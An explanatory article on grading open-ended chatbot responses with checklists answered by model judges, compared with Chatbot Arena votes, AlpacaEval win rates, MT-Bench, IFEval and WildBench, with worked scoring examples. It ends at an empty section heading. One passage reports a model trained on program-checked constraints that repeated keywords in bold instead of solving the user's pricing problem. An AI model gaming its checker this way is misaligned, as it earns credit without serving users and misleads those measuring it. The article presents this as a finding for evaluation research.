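# Checklist-based grading of chat responses by model judges, compared with win rates and other standard benchmarks

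## Standard ways to judge open-ended chat responses

In checklist-based grading, an evaluator takes a request that a user might send to a chatbot and writes short yes/no questions about what a good response would do ("Does the summary mention the deadline?"). A *model judge*, which is a language model that grades or compares other models' responses, then answers those questions about the chatbot's response. Each question is an *item*, and the *checklist score* is the share of items that a response satisfies. In most of the older alternatives, a person or a model judge instead answers one broad question, such as how good a response is or which of two responses is better.

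These methods exist because most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer. A program can grade a multiple-choice exam by matching letters, but it can't grade responses to "Compose an engaging travel blog post about a recent trip to Hawaii" that way, because thousands of quite different posts would be acceptable. Counting the words a post shares with one reference answer mostly penalizes the post for differing from the reference, even if it is just as good.

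Exam scores are a poor substitute for judging open-ended responses directly. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports the effect of training LLaMA-7B, an early open model with no chat training, on about 3,000 good conversations. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge exam, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3, while its score for answering open-ended questions rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10.

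### Human votes

The best-known source of human verdicts is Chatbot Arena, a public website that began in April 2023 as a research project at UC Berkeley and is now a company called Arena. A visitor types any request and reads responses from two models whose names the site hides. The visitor then votes that the left response is better, the right one is better, they are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals the names after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes on anonymous models count toward the rankings. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that visitors compare responses instead of scoring them because it is hard to hold a large crowd of strangers to one grading standard.

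The site converts votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a relative of the Elo system in chess, which gives each model a number R such that the gap between two numbers predicts how often one model beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

Equal ratings predict an even split, and a lead of 100 points predicts that the stronger model wins 64% of the time.

Leading models now score very close together on this scale. In the week of November 9, 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1526 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1522, a gap within the margin of error, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a digest of the leaderboard by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The model in 28th place had 1482 points, so by the formula above, the leader would beat it only about 56% of the time.

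Arena has more than 5 million monthly users. In *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar*, Constantin (2026) reports that every major lab relies on it and that its paid evaluation service brings in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year.

Votes partly reflect how a response is presented. In August 2024, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) added four style features to the rating model: response length and the numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. Length had the largest effect. With style held constant, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of the day and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. But the adjustment is observational, so if longer responses are sometimes better because they explain more, it removes some credit that a model earned.

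Position also affects human judges. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* notes that those voters leaned toward the response on the left and toward models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns. Arena now corrects for both biases.

Voters' standards also change over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share was 17.1%. In 2024, when the data are densest, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat. Voters' comparisons stayed consistent while their standard for "good enough" changed, which is a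 reason for caution about any method in which people grade responses one at a time.

### Model judges that compare two responses

Collecting public votes is too slow for a developer comparing a dozen training runs. AlpacaEval instead uses a model judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo. For each of 805 fixed instructions, the judge reads the instruction, a response from the model under test and a response from a baseline model (also GPT-4 Turbo). It then outputs a probability that the tested model's response is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's *win rate*, which is 50% for a model compared with itself.

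AlpacaEval's designers originally did not correct for length, reasoning that people have a similar preference for longer answers. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could raise a model's rank by making its responses longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a change of prompt could affect the score. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary responses when told to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

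Their remedy is a regression that estimates what the judge would have preferred had the two responses been equally long. It models the judge's preference for model *m* over baseline *b* on instruction *x* as

P(m preferred) = logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δlength / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ]

The first term is the difference in overall strength between the models. In the second term, Δlength is the difference in length and s is its standard deviation. The tanh function flattens out, so a very large difference counts for little more than a large one. The third term accounts for instructions on which the baseline is unusually strong or weak. After fitting the equation, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all 805 instructions to get the length-controlled win rate.

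For GPT-4 Turbo, the length correction narrowed the range of win rates between the concise and detailed prompts to 41.9–51.6%. It narrowed the range less for some other models. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 ranged from 9.4% to 23.2% before the correction and from 21.6% to 33.8% after it. The higher rate fell from about 2.5 times the lower one to 1.6 times, but the gap only shrank from 13.8 to 12.2 percentage points. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that a Llama 3 model's length-controlled win rate still varied from 23% to 29%, depending on the length the prompt asked for.

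Arena-Hard uses a similar design with harder prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, had GPT-4 Turbo check 200,000 Arena prompts for seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge. They discarded the low-scoring prompts and sampled 500 of the rest evenly across topics, which left mostly technical problems. The judge first writes its own answer, then reads the two responses and rates its preference on a five-point scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. It judges each prompt twice, swapping the order of the responses, so each model gets 1,000 judgments. A Bradley–Terry fit converts these judgments into a win rate against the baseline, and evaluating each model costs about $20.

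Once a model wins almost every comparison against a fixed opponent, further improvement barely raises its win rate. The baselines in these two papers are GPT-4 models from 2023, so both benchmarks, in their 2024 form, are of little use for ranking the leading models of 2026. They suit small models better. For example, *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik et al., 2025) used AlpacaEval to track an 8-billion-parameter model whose win rate was 33.5%.

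### Model judges that give one score

Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench, which scores a model's responses without comparing them to another model's. It has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, math and roleplay. The second turn builds on the first. For example, one question asks for a blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 scores each turn out of 10, and the tested model's result is the average of all 160 scores.

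Scoring each response on its own takes fewer judgments than comparing every model with every other, but it can blur small differences. Zheng and colleagues also expected absolute scores to shift more than comparisons when the judge model changes. The blurring soon became a practical problem for MT-Bench. For 20 leading models in April 2024, Li and colleagues counted the pairs whose confidence intervals on each benchmark did not overlap. Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of pairs, while MT-Bench separated 22.6%, too few to be useful for ranking strong models.

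MT-Bench is now important for historical reasons, because it supplied the early evidence that a model judge could stand in for people. Zheng and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare responses from six models, and had GPT-4 judge the same pairs. Excluding ties, GPT-4 picked the same response as a person 85% of the time on first-turn questions, while two people picked the same response 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures drop to 66% and 63%.

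The six models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, and GPT-4's agreement with people varied widely around the average, from about 70% on closely matched models to nearly 100% on the most lopsided pairs. For a developer choosing between two good models, agreement will be closer to 70%.

### Known faults of model judges

In *overall grading*, the judge gives one score or one preference without separate verdicts on particular points, so irrelevant features of a response can affect the result. Zheng and colleagues tested for several of these features.

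The first was the order in which the judge saw the responses. GPT-3.5 answered the same questions twice, producing pairs of very similar responses, and the judge compared each pair in both orders. GPT-4 reached the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude v1 in 24%. The inconsistent verdicts mostly favored whichever response came first. The test was severe, since even people could not always tell the responses apart. The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only when the verdicts match, which doubles the number of judgments and records inconsistent verdicts as ties.

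To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 responses that contained a numbered list and inserted a rephrased copy before each list, adding no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each judged the padded version better in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in 2. People also like longer responses, so a judge that imitated voters accurately would show some preference for length. But Dubois and colleagues found that removing the effect of length brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Arena's, which suggests that the judge favored length more than voters did.

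There is less evidence that judges favor their own style. GPT-4 gave its own responses a win rate about 10% higher than people gave them, and Claude v1 favored itself by about 25%, but GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. Zheng and colleagues did not treat the effect as established. Isolating it would require rewriting one model's response in another's style without changing its quality, which is hard.

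Judges can also be plainly wrong. GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to 10 math questions, with each pair shown in both orders, and accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of the 20 trials. Some of these failures were on problems it could solve when asked separately. When it solved each problem first and was then shown its own solution as a reference, it failed in 3 trials.

All of these numbers come from 2023 judges, so they aren't reliable estimates for current models. Arena-Hard still swaps the order of responses and AlpacaEval still corrects for length, both to address faults on this list.

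### Constraints that a program can check

Some requests contain requirements that a program can check without a judge. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts. Each prompt has one or more constraints of 25 types, such as writing at least 400 words, using no commas, or putting the whole output in JSON. A short program reads the response and returns true or false for each constraint.

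The two main scores are instruction-level accuracy, the share of all constraints that the model met, and prompt-level accuracy, the share of prompts on which it met every constraint. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 83.6% on the first and 76.9% on the second. Checklist grading has the same two scores, with the *strict pass rate* corresponding to prompt-level accuracy.

These checks can wrongly fail a response. If a user asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, a literal text match fails. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report a loose accuracy, for which the program repeats the check after removing bold and italic markers, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. The bolded postscript then passes, but so do some responses that broke a word limit, because removing a line shortens the response.

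Researchers still report IFEval scores, although the benchmark is saturated. Pyatkin and colleagues noted in 2025 that models with as few as 2 billion parameters were scoring above 80%, and attributed this largely to overfitting on the 25 constraint types. *Jais 2* (2026), on a family of Arabic-centered models, follows IFEval's scoring but gives zero to any response that is in the wrong language or full of repetition, however many constraints it meets. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses IFEval alongside its successor, IFBench.

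Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test whether the skill carries over to constraints that models have not practiced. It adds 58 new types of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of declarative sentences to questions, to 300 prompts from real users. Leading models of early 2025 scored below 50%. The benchmark still distinguished between models in May 2026, according to its publisher, Ai2 (2026). Artificial Analysis, an independent testing organization, included it in its overall index of model capability, and Grok 4.20 had the top IFBench score, 82.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 was close to the top of the overall index, but it and other Claude models in a group scored between 54% and 59% on IFBench. General capability evidently does not guarantee that a model can meet exact constraints.

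Short scripts can't check whether a response has a funny tone or explains enough without explaining too much, and users often ask for such things. Newer benchmarks use written grading criteria to judge these qualities. *LIFT* (2026) lists two with expert-written rubrics. One of them, AdvancedIF, has 1,645 prompts with an average of 6 to 10 criteria each.

### Doing what the user asked and being what the user prefers

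IFEval measures *instruction following*, and Arena measures *user preference*. Instruction following means doing what the request states or plainly implies. User preference means which response people choose or rate higher, for whatever reason. People usually prefer responses that follow instructions, since they tend to like getting what they asked for.

Voter preference and instruction following can also conflict. Pyatkin and colleagues describe a request for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears more than once. An ordinary recipe breaks this condition because it repeats words like "the" and "cream". A recipe that meets it will be stilted and hard to cook from. A voter might well choose the ordinary recipe, but a grader of instruction following would still have to mark it down.

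In training, the same researchers rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model only for meeting constraints that a program could verify. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6, but its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 33.5% to 21.3%.

At least some of that fall comes from responses that fail the user's request, rather than from differences in taste. In one prompt, the user asked for the price that would maximize a flower shop's profit and added some keyword and formatting constraints. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold instead of solving the problem. A program that checks only the constraints gives such a response credit, so program-checked accuracy measures only part of instruction following. Adding a reward for general quality brought the AlpacaEval win rate back to 31.6% and kept IFEval at 86.1, but IFBench dropped to 30, losing most of the gain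 on unfamiliar constraints.

### Statistics for comparing judges with people

Researchers check a model judge against *human labels*, which are human verdicts used as the standard. Suppose a person and a model judge answer the same 100 checklist items. Both mark "yes" on 80 and "no" on 5. Only the judge marks "yes" on 10, and only the person marks "yes" on the other 5.

- *Percentage agreement* is the share of items on which the two verdicts match. Here it is 85%, which sounds better than it is, because both raters mark "yes" most of the time and would often match by luck.
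- *Cohen's kappa* corrects for that luck. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement follows from how often each rater marks "yes". Here the person does so on 85% of items and the judge on 90%, so chance agreement is 78% and kappa is 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.
- *Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). In this example it is also 0.32. Its advantage is range: it handles any number of raters and missing ratings, and on a 1–5 scale it can treat 4 against 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5.
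- *F1* looks at one kind of verdict at a time. It is the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the judge's "yes" marks the person shares) and recall (how many of the person's "yes" marks the judge finds). For "yes" it is 0.91 here. For "no" it is 0.40, so this judge is poor at catching failures.

Two further statistics compare scores across whole models.

- *Pearson correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, from −1 to 1. If three models score 50, 60 and 70 on a benchmark and have Arena ratings of 1300, 1310 and 1500, it is 0.89. (Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, and here it would be 1.) WildBench, a benchmark that supplies its judge with checklists, reaches 0.98 with Arena ratings, as Lin, Deng and colleagues report in *WildBench*.
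- *Kendall's tau* uses only the order. It is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Four models make six pairs, so with one pair reversed tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

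## How a checklist evaluation is built and scored

To build and score a checklist evaluation, designers choose requests, write and check the items, collect the judge's verdicts and combine them into a score. Choices at any step can change which model ranks higher, and these choices differ considerably between checklist benchmarks.

### Choosing the requests

Some designers collect requests from real users. For WildBench, Lin and colleagues started with WildChat, a collection of one million conversations between people and a chatbot. They dropped requests shorter than 10 tokens or longer than 3,000, where a token is a word or a piece of one. They also dropped conversations of more than five turns, anything toxic or not in English, and near-duplicates, and kept only the last conversation from each device. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus then rated the difficulty of each request,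 and the team discarded those that all three rated easy or very easy. They sampled 1,500 of the remaining requests at random, roughly preserving the original mix of tasks. Human reviewers removed the nonsensical ones, leaving 1,024.

Real requests often make sense only in context. In one WildBench conversation, a user wants a spreadsheet formula that finds the last matching value in a column. The user reports that the chatbot's formula doesn't work, gets the same formula again and asks for an alternative. The checklist items for that last request have to cover the whole exchange, so the judge also sees the earlier turns.

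Other designers write the requests themselves, which lets them include more requirements. For *INFOBENCH*, Qin, Song and colleagues (2024) took about half of their 500 requests from an earlier dataset and had experts write the rest. The experts' requests have 6.3 checklist items each on average, compared with 2.7 for the borrowed ones. For *CFBench*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) filtered several million instructions from online logs and standard language tasks, then had models and annotators turn the best into 1,000 Chinese requests with about four constraints each.

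Hand-written requests can contain accidental patterns. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, by Wen, Ke and colleagues, introduces ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 requests, many with conditions such as "if the painting contains an animal, describe it in Chinese". When a request had two branches, the annotators made the first one correct about 70% of the time. A model that always followed the first branch would have scored well without understanding the condition, so the team added variants of these requests to balance how often each branch was correct.

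### Writing the items

An item should contain one requirement, have a yes or no answer, and come from the request, not from any particular response. *XIFBench* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, gave GPT-4o nearly the same rules for writing items: derive each one strictly from the instruction without inferring anything, make it indivisible, and phrase it as a yes/no question. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, calls such criteria "atomic" and contrasts them with "analytic" criteria, where the judge scores separate dimensions such as clarity.

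One WildBench request shows how hard the rules are to keep. A user wants an essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit's effect on the global economy, trade and development, and on the role of young people in shaping the future. It should be beautiful and poetic, with an extensive vocabulary, plenty of factual data and some references to ancient Indian history. Lin and colleagues published six of the items for this request. In shortened form, they are:

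1. Is the essay longer than 1,200 words?
2. Is the language beautiful and poetic, with an extensive vocabulary?
3. Does the essay contain a significant amount of data on the summit's effects on the economy, trade and development?
4. Does it refer to the role of young people in shaping the future?
5. Does it include ancient Indian historical references?
6. Is its structure clear and logical?

Item 2 breaks the one-requirement rule. An essay can be poetic and still use plain words, and then neither "yes" nor "no" is correct. The fix is to split the item into "Does the essay use poetic devices, such as imagery or metaphor?" and "Does the essay use a wide vocabulary?" Both are easier to answer than the original. But they leave out "beautiful," because there is no obvious way to turn it into a question that careful readers would answer alike.

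Vague items are often hard to repair because a clearer item usually tests something narrower than what the user wanted. For example, InFoBench includes a request for a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews, and one item on the checklist for that request is whether the questionnaire is helpful. Qin and colleagues concede that people don't agree on what "helpful" means. "Do the questions cover the guest's own stay?" would be clearer, but a questionnaire could pass that item and still be useless.

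Item 6 has a different problem, because the user never asked for a clear structure. Most readers want one, so the item is sensible for judging overall quality, but it goes beyond strict instruction following. A WildBench checklist mixes items that test instruction following with items that test overall quality.

The rule against drawing items from a response protects good answers that take another approach. Suppose a designer reads an excellent essay that mentions the 2008 G20 leaders' meeting in Washington, and adds an item about that meeting. An equally good essay that uses other facts would then lose credit for omitting something the user didn't request.

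*AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) describes a software library that reimplements ten published checklist methods. In four of them, called "contrastive," a model compares better and worse responses to the same request and writes checklist items about what separates them. These items can cover qualities that the user expects but doesn't state, though they also depend on which responses the designer collected.

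### One request or one general quality

The G20 items apply only to the request they were written for. Other checklists cover a general quality, such as the coherence of a summary, and the judge applies the same items to every response. One such item might be "Does each sentence follow from the one before it?"

Zhou and Tan distinguish three ways to produce a general checklist. Designers can start with dimensions experts have defined and break each into questions, as CheckEval does. They can turn reviewers' comments into questions and merge the duplicates. Or they can record people and models thinking aloud as they evaluate texts, then extract the criteria these evaluators use.

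A general checklist makes scores comparable across requests because every response is graded on the same items. But a judge using a general checklist for coherence would give full marks to a fluent G20 essay that left out the Indian history the request asked for. To measure instruction following, a checklist has to take its items from the individual request.

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, has both criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations and 34 "consensus" criteria that apply across many of them. *Does the Citation Matter* (2026) used HealthBench criteria to grade 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. Of the 41,180 criteria used, 85% were specific to one conversation. About 30% described content that a response should avoid. Designers of instruction-following checklists tend to leave out criteria of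 this kind.

### Checking the items

A bad item can lower the score of every model on the benchmark, so most designers have people review the items. In InFoBench, one expert wrote each request and its items, and a second expert had to agree that the request was natural and that the items were clear and indivisible. For WildBench, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus each proposed items, and Lin and colleagues combined the two lists into a checklist of 5 to 10 questions to reduce the bias of either model. They then reviewed the questions by hand for clarity and relevance. CFBench's annotators revised model-written checklists over several rounds. Three inspectors later sampled 100 of its requests and rated 93% of the checklists high quality.

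Zhou and Tan's library automates some of this work. It can merge items that mean the same thing, remove items that are too general or too specific, test whether a model can enforce each item, and search for a shorter list that works as well. Merging duplicates matters most for scoring, because two items about the same requirement give that requirement double weight.

None of these filters can detect a requirement that is missing from the checklist. If the G20 checklist had no item on young people, every item on it could still be clear, relevant and indivisible. A reviewer has to reread the request to notice the gap.

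### Collecting the verdicts

The simplest procedure is to show the judge the request, one response and one checklist item, and ask for a yes or no. With 1,000 requests and eight items per request, that takes 8,000 judge calls for every model tested. Putting all eight items into one call cuts the number to 1,000.

Using fewer calls can make verdicts less accurate. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two procedures on medical and scientific questions, using two open models as judges. Grading all items in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, also gave more "yes" verdicts, particularly on items in the early and middle parts of the list. The larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, changed much less, so the problem may be minor for the strongest current judges. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority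 vote of three stronger models, rather than with human verdicts.

In the same experiments, asking the judge for its verdict before its explanation gave the highest accuracy in five of the eight settings, perhaps because a weak judge's mistaken explanation can lead it to the wrong verdict. Many prompts use the opposite order. Replacing yes/no verdicts with a 0–10 rating for each item made GPT-OSS-20B less accurate in all four of its settings but made Qwen2.5-3B more accurate in three.

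InFoBench gives GPT-4 the checklist items one after another in the same conversation, with its earlier answers still in context. This is a compromise between grading each item in a separate call and grading them all in one. It should keep the verdicts consistent, though an early mistake can influence later ones.

The judge also needs a rule for partial success. In InFoBench, the judge must answer "no" for any deviation, however small. One request is for ten hotel reviews of one sentence each, and a single two-sentence review fails the item, just as ten would. The standard prompt in Zhang, Li and colleagues' experiments similarly requires a response to meet every part of an item, except that it needn't include every example listed after words like "such as". With rules this strict, the score can depend a good deal on whether the item writer split the compound items.

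Language models are unreliable at counting, so ComplexBench uses a program for it. For an item about length, a model extracts the relevant part of the response, then a short script counts the words. Wen and colleagues found that, on the 17% of items a program could check, agreement with human labels was 95% when scripts were used and 82% when GPT-4 judged alone. The G20 item on 1,200 words is well suited to a script.

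### Averaging verdicts or guiding a judge

In InFoBench, CFBench and ComplexBench, the judge answers the checklist items and a formula turns the answers into a score. Anyone can trace a low score to the failed items, but anything the checklist leaves out does not affect the score.

Designers can also show the checklist to a judge that gives a response one score, or to a judge that compares two responses. WildBench does both. The judge reads the items but doesn't have to answer them one by one, and the prompt includes the instruction "do not limit your assessment to the checklist".

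Both WildBench methods are therefore overall grading with a checklist as guidance. The judge can reward a strength that is not on the checklist. It can also favor length or a familiar style, as in other overall grading, and nobody can tell how much a particular item counted. Because of these differences, WildBench's close match with Arena ratings is only weak evidence about averaged verdicts. An experiment in which averaged verdicts match human labels is likewise weak evidence about WildBench.

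### WildBench's two scores

For the single score, GPT-4 Turbo reads the conversation, the response and the checklist. It writes down the response's strengths and weaknesses, then gives a score S from 1 to 10. A 5 or 6 means a fair response with some problems, and a 9 or 10 means a perfect one. Lin and colleagues treat 5 as borderline acceptable and rescale each score so that 5 becomes zero:

S′ = (S − 5) × 2

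A model's result is the average of S′ over all 1,024 requests.

The paper's main table must show S′ multiplied by ten, because S′ can't exceed 10 and the table's highest value, for GPT-4o, is 65.3. GPT-4o's average S′ is therefore 6.53, which corresponds to an average of about 8.3 on the judge's original scale. The lowest entry, 6.2 for Gemma-2B, corresponds to about 5.3. This stretching makes small differences look bigger than they are. GPT-4o leads Claude 3 Opus by 2.2 points in the table, which is 0.11 points on the judge's scale.

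For the comparison score, the judge reads two responses with the checklist, analyzes each one and picks one of five outcomes. The tested model gets

- +1 if its response is much better,
- +0.5 if it is slightly better,
- 0 for a tie,
- −0.5 if it is slightly worse,
- −1 if it is much worse.

The paper gives these values, but in the project's online documentation Lin and colleagues use 100 and 50 instead of 1 and 0.5. The table uses the larger scale.

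The evaluation compares each model with three baselines of different strength: GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B Chat. GPT-4o scored 1.5, 46.3 and 59.3 against them, respectively, and its overall result is the average, 35.7. Using three baselines makes the measure useful for a wider range of models than using one, because a weak model that loses nearly every comparison with GPT-4 Turbo can still show improvement against Llama 2.

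An optional rule limits the advantage of length. A slight win becomes a tie if the winning response is more than K characters longer than the other. A response that is much better keeps its win, however long it is. Lin and colleagues tested K values of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000, as well as no limit, and report that 500 gave the best match with human votes. Leaderboard users can choose their own K, and the paper's main table doesn't apply the rule.

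Five hundred characters, or roughly 80 words, is a large difference in length for a one-paragraph answer but a small one for a 1,200-word essay. A fixed threshold therefore cancels many more slight wins on long tasks than on short ones.

Scoring a model on its own costs about $5 and takes ten minutes, while the comparisons cost three to four times as much. *WB-Elo Computation*, a technical note on the project, estimates that comparing every pair among 50 models would cost about $18,000, and describes a cheaper substitute based on the single scores. A model wins an imaginary comparison if its score on a request is at least 3 points higher than the other model's, and any smaller gap is a tie. These results then update the models' existing Arena ratings, and models without one start at 1,000.

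### Combining separate verdicts

There are three common ways to combine the judge's answers into one score for a model. Suppose there are N requests, request *i* has m_i items, and r_ij is 1 if the response to request *i* satisfies item *j* and 0 otherwise.

The *per-response average* gives every request equal weight. It is the checklist score of each response, averaged over the requests:

(1/N) Σ_i [ (1/m_i) Σ_j r_ij ]

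The *pooled average* gives every item equal weight. InFoBench introduced it for checklists as the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio, or DRFR:

DRFR = Σ_i Σ_j r_ij / Σ_i m_i

For the strict pass rate, the formula is:

(1/N) Σ_i Π_j r_ij

The product Π_j r_ij is 1 when all the verdicts are "yes" and 0 otherwise.

The per-response and pooled averages are equal when all checklists have the same length. When lengths differ, requests with longer checklists count for more in the pooled average. InFoBench's harder half has 248 of the 500 requests but 1,560 of the 2,250 items, so it accounts for 69% of the DRFR. This weighting put Claude 2.1 third among the six models that Qin and colleagues tested, with a DRFR of 86.4%. It satisfied 82.9% of items in the easier half and 87.9% in the harder half. If the two halves counted in proportion to their requests, Claude 2.1 would score 85.4% and fall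 to fifth, behind Gemini Pro and Llama 2 70B.

The strict pass rate is much lower than either average, and it falls as checklists get longer. If a model satisfies each item with 95% probability, independently of the others, it will pass a five-item checklist 77% of the time and a ten-item checklist 60% of the time. Judge errors compound in the same way. A judge that wrongly marks 5% of satisfied items as failed would fail 40% of perfect responses on a ten-item checklist.

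Both kinds of scoring are in use, sometimes in the same table. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports results on several medical benchmarks, all on a scale from 0 to 100. The HealthBench Professional score is an average with partial credit, while the PhysicianBench score is the share of cases in which the model passed every checkpoint, so a 60 on one means something very different from a 60 on the other.

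### Weights and priorities

All three formulas treat a missing bullet point as seriously as a missing answer. The usual correction is to give item *j* a weight w_j:

score = Σ_j w_j r_j / Σ_j max(w_j, 0)

When all the weights are positive, the score is an ordinary weighted average. HealthBench also uses negative weights. Each of its criteria is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a "yes" on a negative criterion means the response contains something harmful or wrong. The denominator is the sum of only the positive points, so a response that does everything right scores 1, and a sufficiently harmful response scores below zero.

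Implementations treat negative scores differently. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the official procedure averages the scores of all conversations and then limits only the average to the range from 0 to 1. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) gives pseudocode that limits each response's score instead. If a model has one response at −0.4 and another at 0.6, its score is 0.1 under the official procedure but 0.3 under the pseudocode, which raises the −0.4 to 0 before averaging.

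CFBench uses priorities instead of numerical weights. Each item is either primary, meaning central to what the user wants, or secondary. A response that misses any primary item fails. If it satisfies all of them, its score is 0.5 + 0.5 × A, where A is the share of secondary items it satisfies. It passes if the score is above 0.8, which requires satisfying more than 60% of the secondary items. CFBench bases this threshold on user feedback about how many misses people tolerate.

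One of their examples is a request to introduce the first two Llama models in a numbered list, within limits on words and sentences. The content is the primary item, and the other three are secondary. A response that breaks one secondary constraint passes with a score of 0.83, while one that meets all three but leaves out some of the content fails, even though both satisfy three of the four items.

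The priority pass rate usually falls between the per-response average and the strict pass rate. Calculated from the same verdicts on the harder half of CFBench, GPT-4o's per-response average was 81.6%, its priority pass rate was 58.2% and its strict pass rate was 43.8%.

Weights and priorities bring the score closer to what a user would care about, if the designer understands the user correctly. They also require the designer to decide how much each checklist item matters, which is rarely clear from the request.

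### Items that depend on other items

Some items make sense only if the response has satisfied an earlier one. In one ComplexBench task, the model must describe a painting, the *Mona Lisa*, in under 100 words. If the painting contains an animal, the model should then describe the animal in Chinese. If not, it should give the year of the work, then the background, then the impact. The checklist for this task has ten items.

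Item 4 is whether the model correctly recognizes that there is no animal. Items 5 to 10, on the year, the background and the impact, all depend on it. If the verdict on item 4 is "no", all six become "no" as well. In general, for an item *q* that depends on a set of other items Dep(q), the final verdict is

r′_q = r_q × Π_{p ∈ Dep(q)} r_p

ComplexBench then calculates the DRFR from the final verdicts.

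This stops a model from collecting credit on the wrong branch, but it is harsher on sequences. Suppose a response describes the *Mona Lisa* well, skips the year, and then gives an accurate background and impact. A judge that took each item alone might mark three items "no": giving the year, getting it right, and continuing from the year to the background. The item on the background's accuracy and both items on the impact also depend on the year, so they become "no" too. The score drops from 7/10 to 4/10, though few users would think the response that bad.

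Wen and colleagues tested the adjustment on 500 pairs of responses that people had compared. It raised agreement with the human comparisons from 57.4% to 61.4%. This modest gain doesn't show whether the rule for sequences helps as much as the rule for branches.

### Scoring the G20 essay each way

A model might write a 1,350-word G20 essay that is poetic, full of data, well organized and attentive to young people, but contains nothing about ancient India. The judge would mark items 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 "yes" and item 5 "no".

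This example uses some invented details to illustrate the other scoring methods. The weighted score gives 10 points to the question about data, 8 each to those about language and young people, 6 to length, and 4 each to Indian references and structure, for a total of 40. The priority score treats the questions about data and young people as primary. The dependent item is an added seventh question, "Are the ancient Indian references accurate?"

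Suppose the WildBench judge gives the essay 7 out of 10. In the comparisons, it finds the essay slightly worse than GPT-4 Turbo's, slightly better than Claude 3 Haiku's and much better than Llama 2's. The essay is about as long as GPT-4 Turbo's and 800 characters longer than Haiku's.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist score | 5/6 | 83% |
| Strict pass | one item failed | fail |
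| Weighted score | 36/40 | 90% |
| Priority score | 0.5 + 0.5 × 3/4 = 0.875 | pass |
| With the dependent item | 5/7 | 71% |
| WildBench single score | (7 − 5) × 2 = 4 | 40 on the table's scale |
| WildBench comparison | (−0.5 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.33 | 33 on the table's scale |
| WildBench comparison, K = 500 | (−0.5 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.17 | 17 on the table's scale |

The weighted and priority results depend on treating the Indian references as a minor detail, but it isn't clear from the request whether they are. If the user needed the essay for a course on Indian history, those references would be primary and the essay would fail.

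The WildBench results could also change even if the verdicts on the six items stayed the same. A judge might give the essay an 8 because of its prose, which would raise the essay's score in the table from 40 to 60.

With more than one request, the score also depends on how the results are averaged. Suppose the same model has only one other task, with a two-item checklist, and its response satisfies both items. The model's per-response average is (5/6 + 1)/2, or 92%. Its DRFR is 7/8, or 88%, and its strict pass rate is 50%.

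## What checklist scores show that win rates do not

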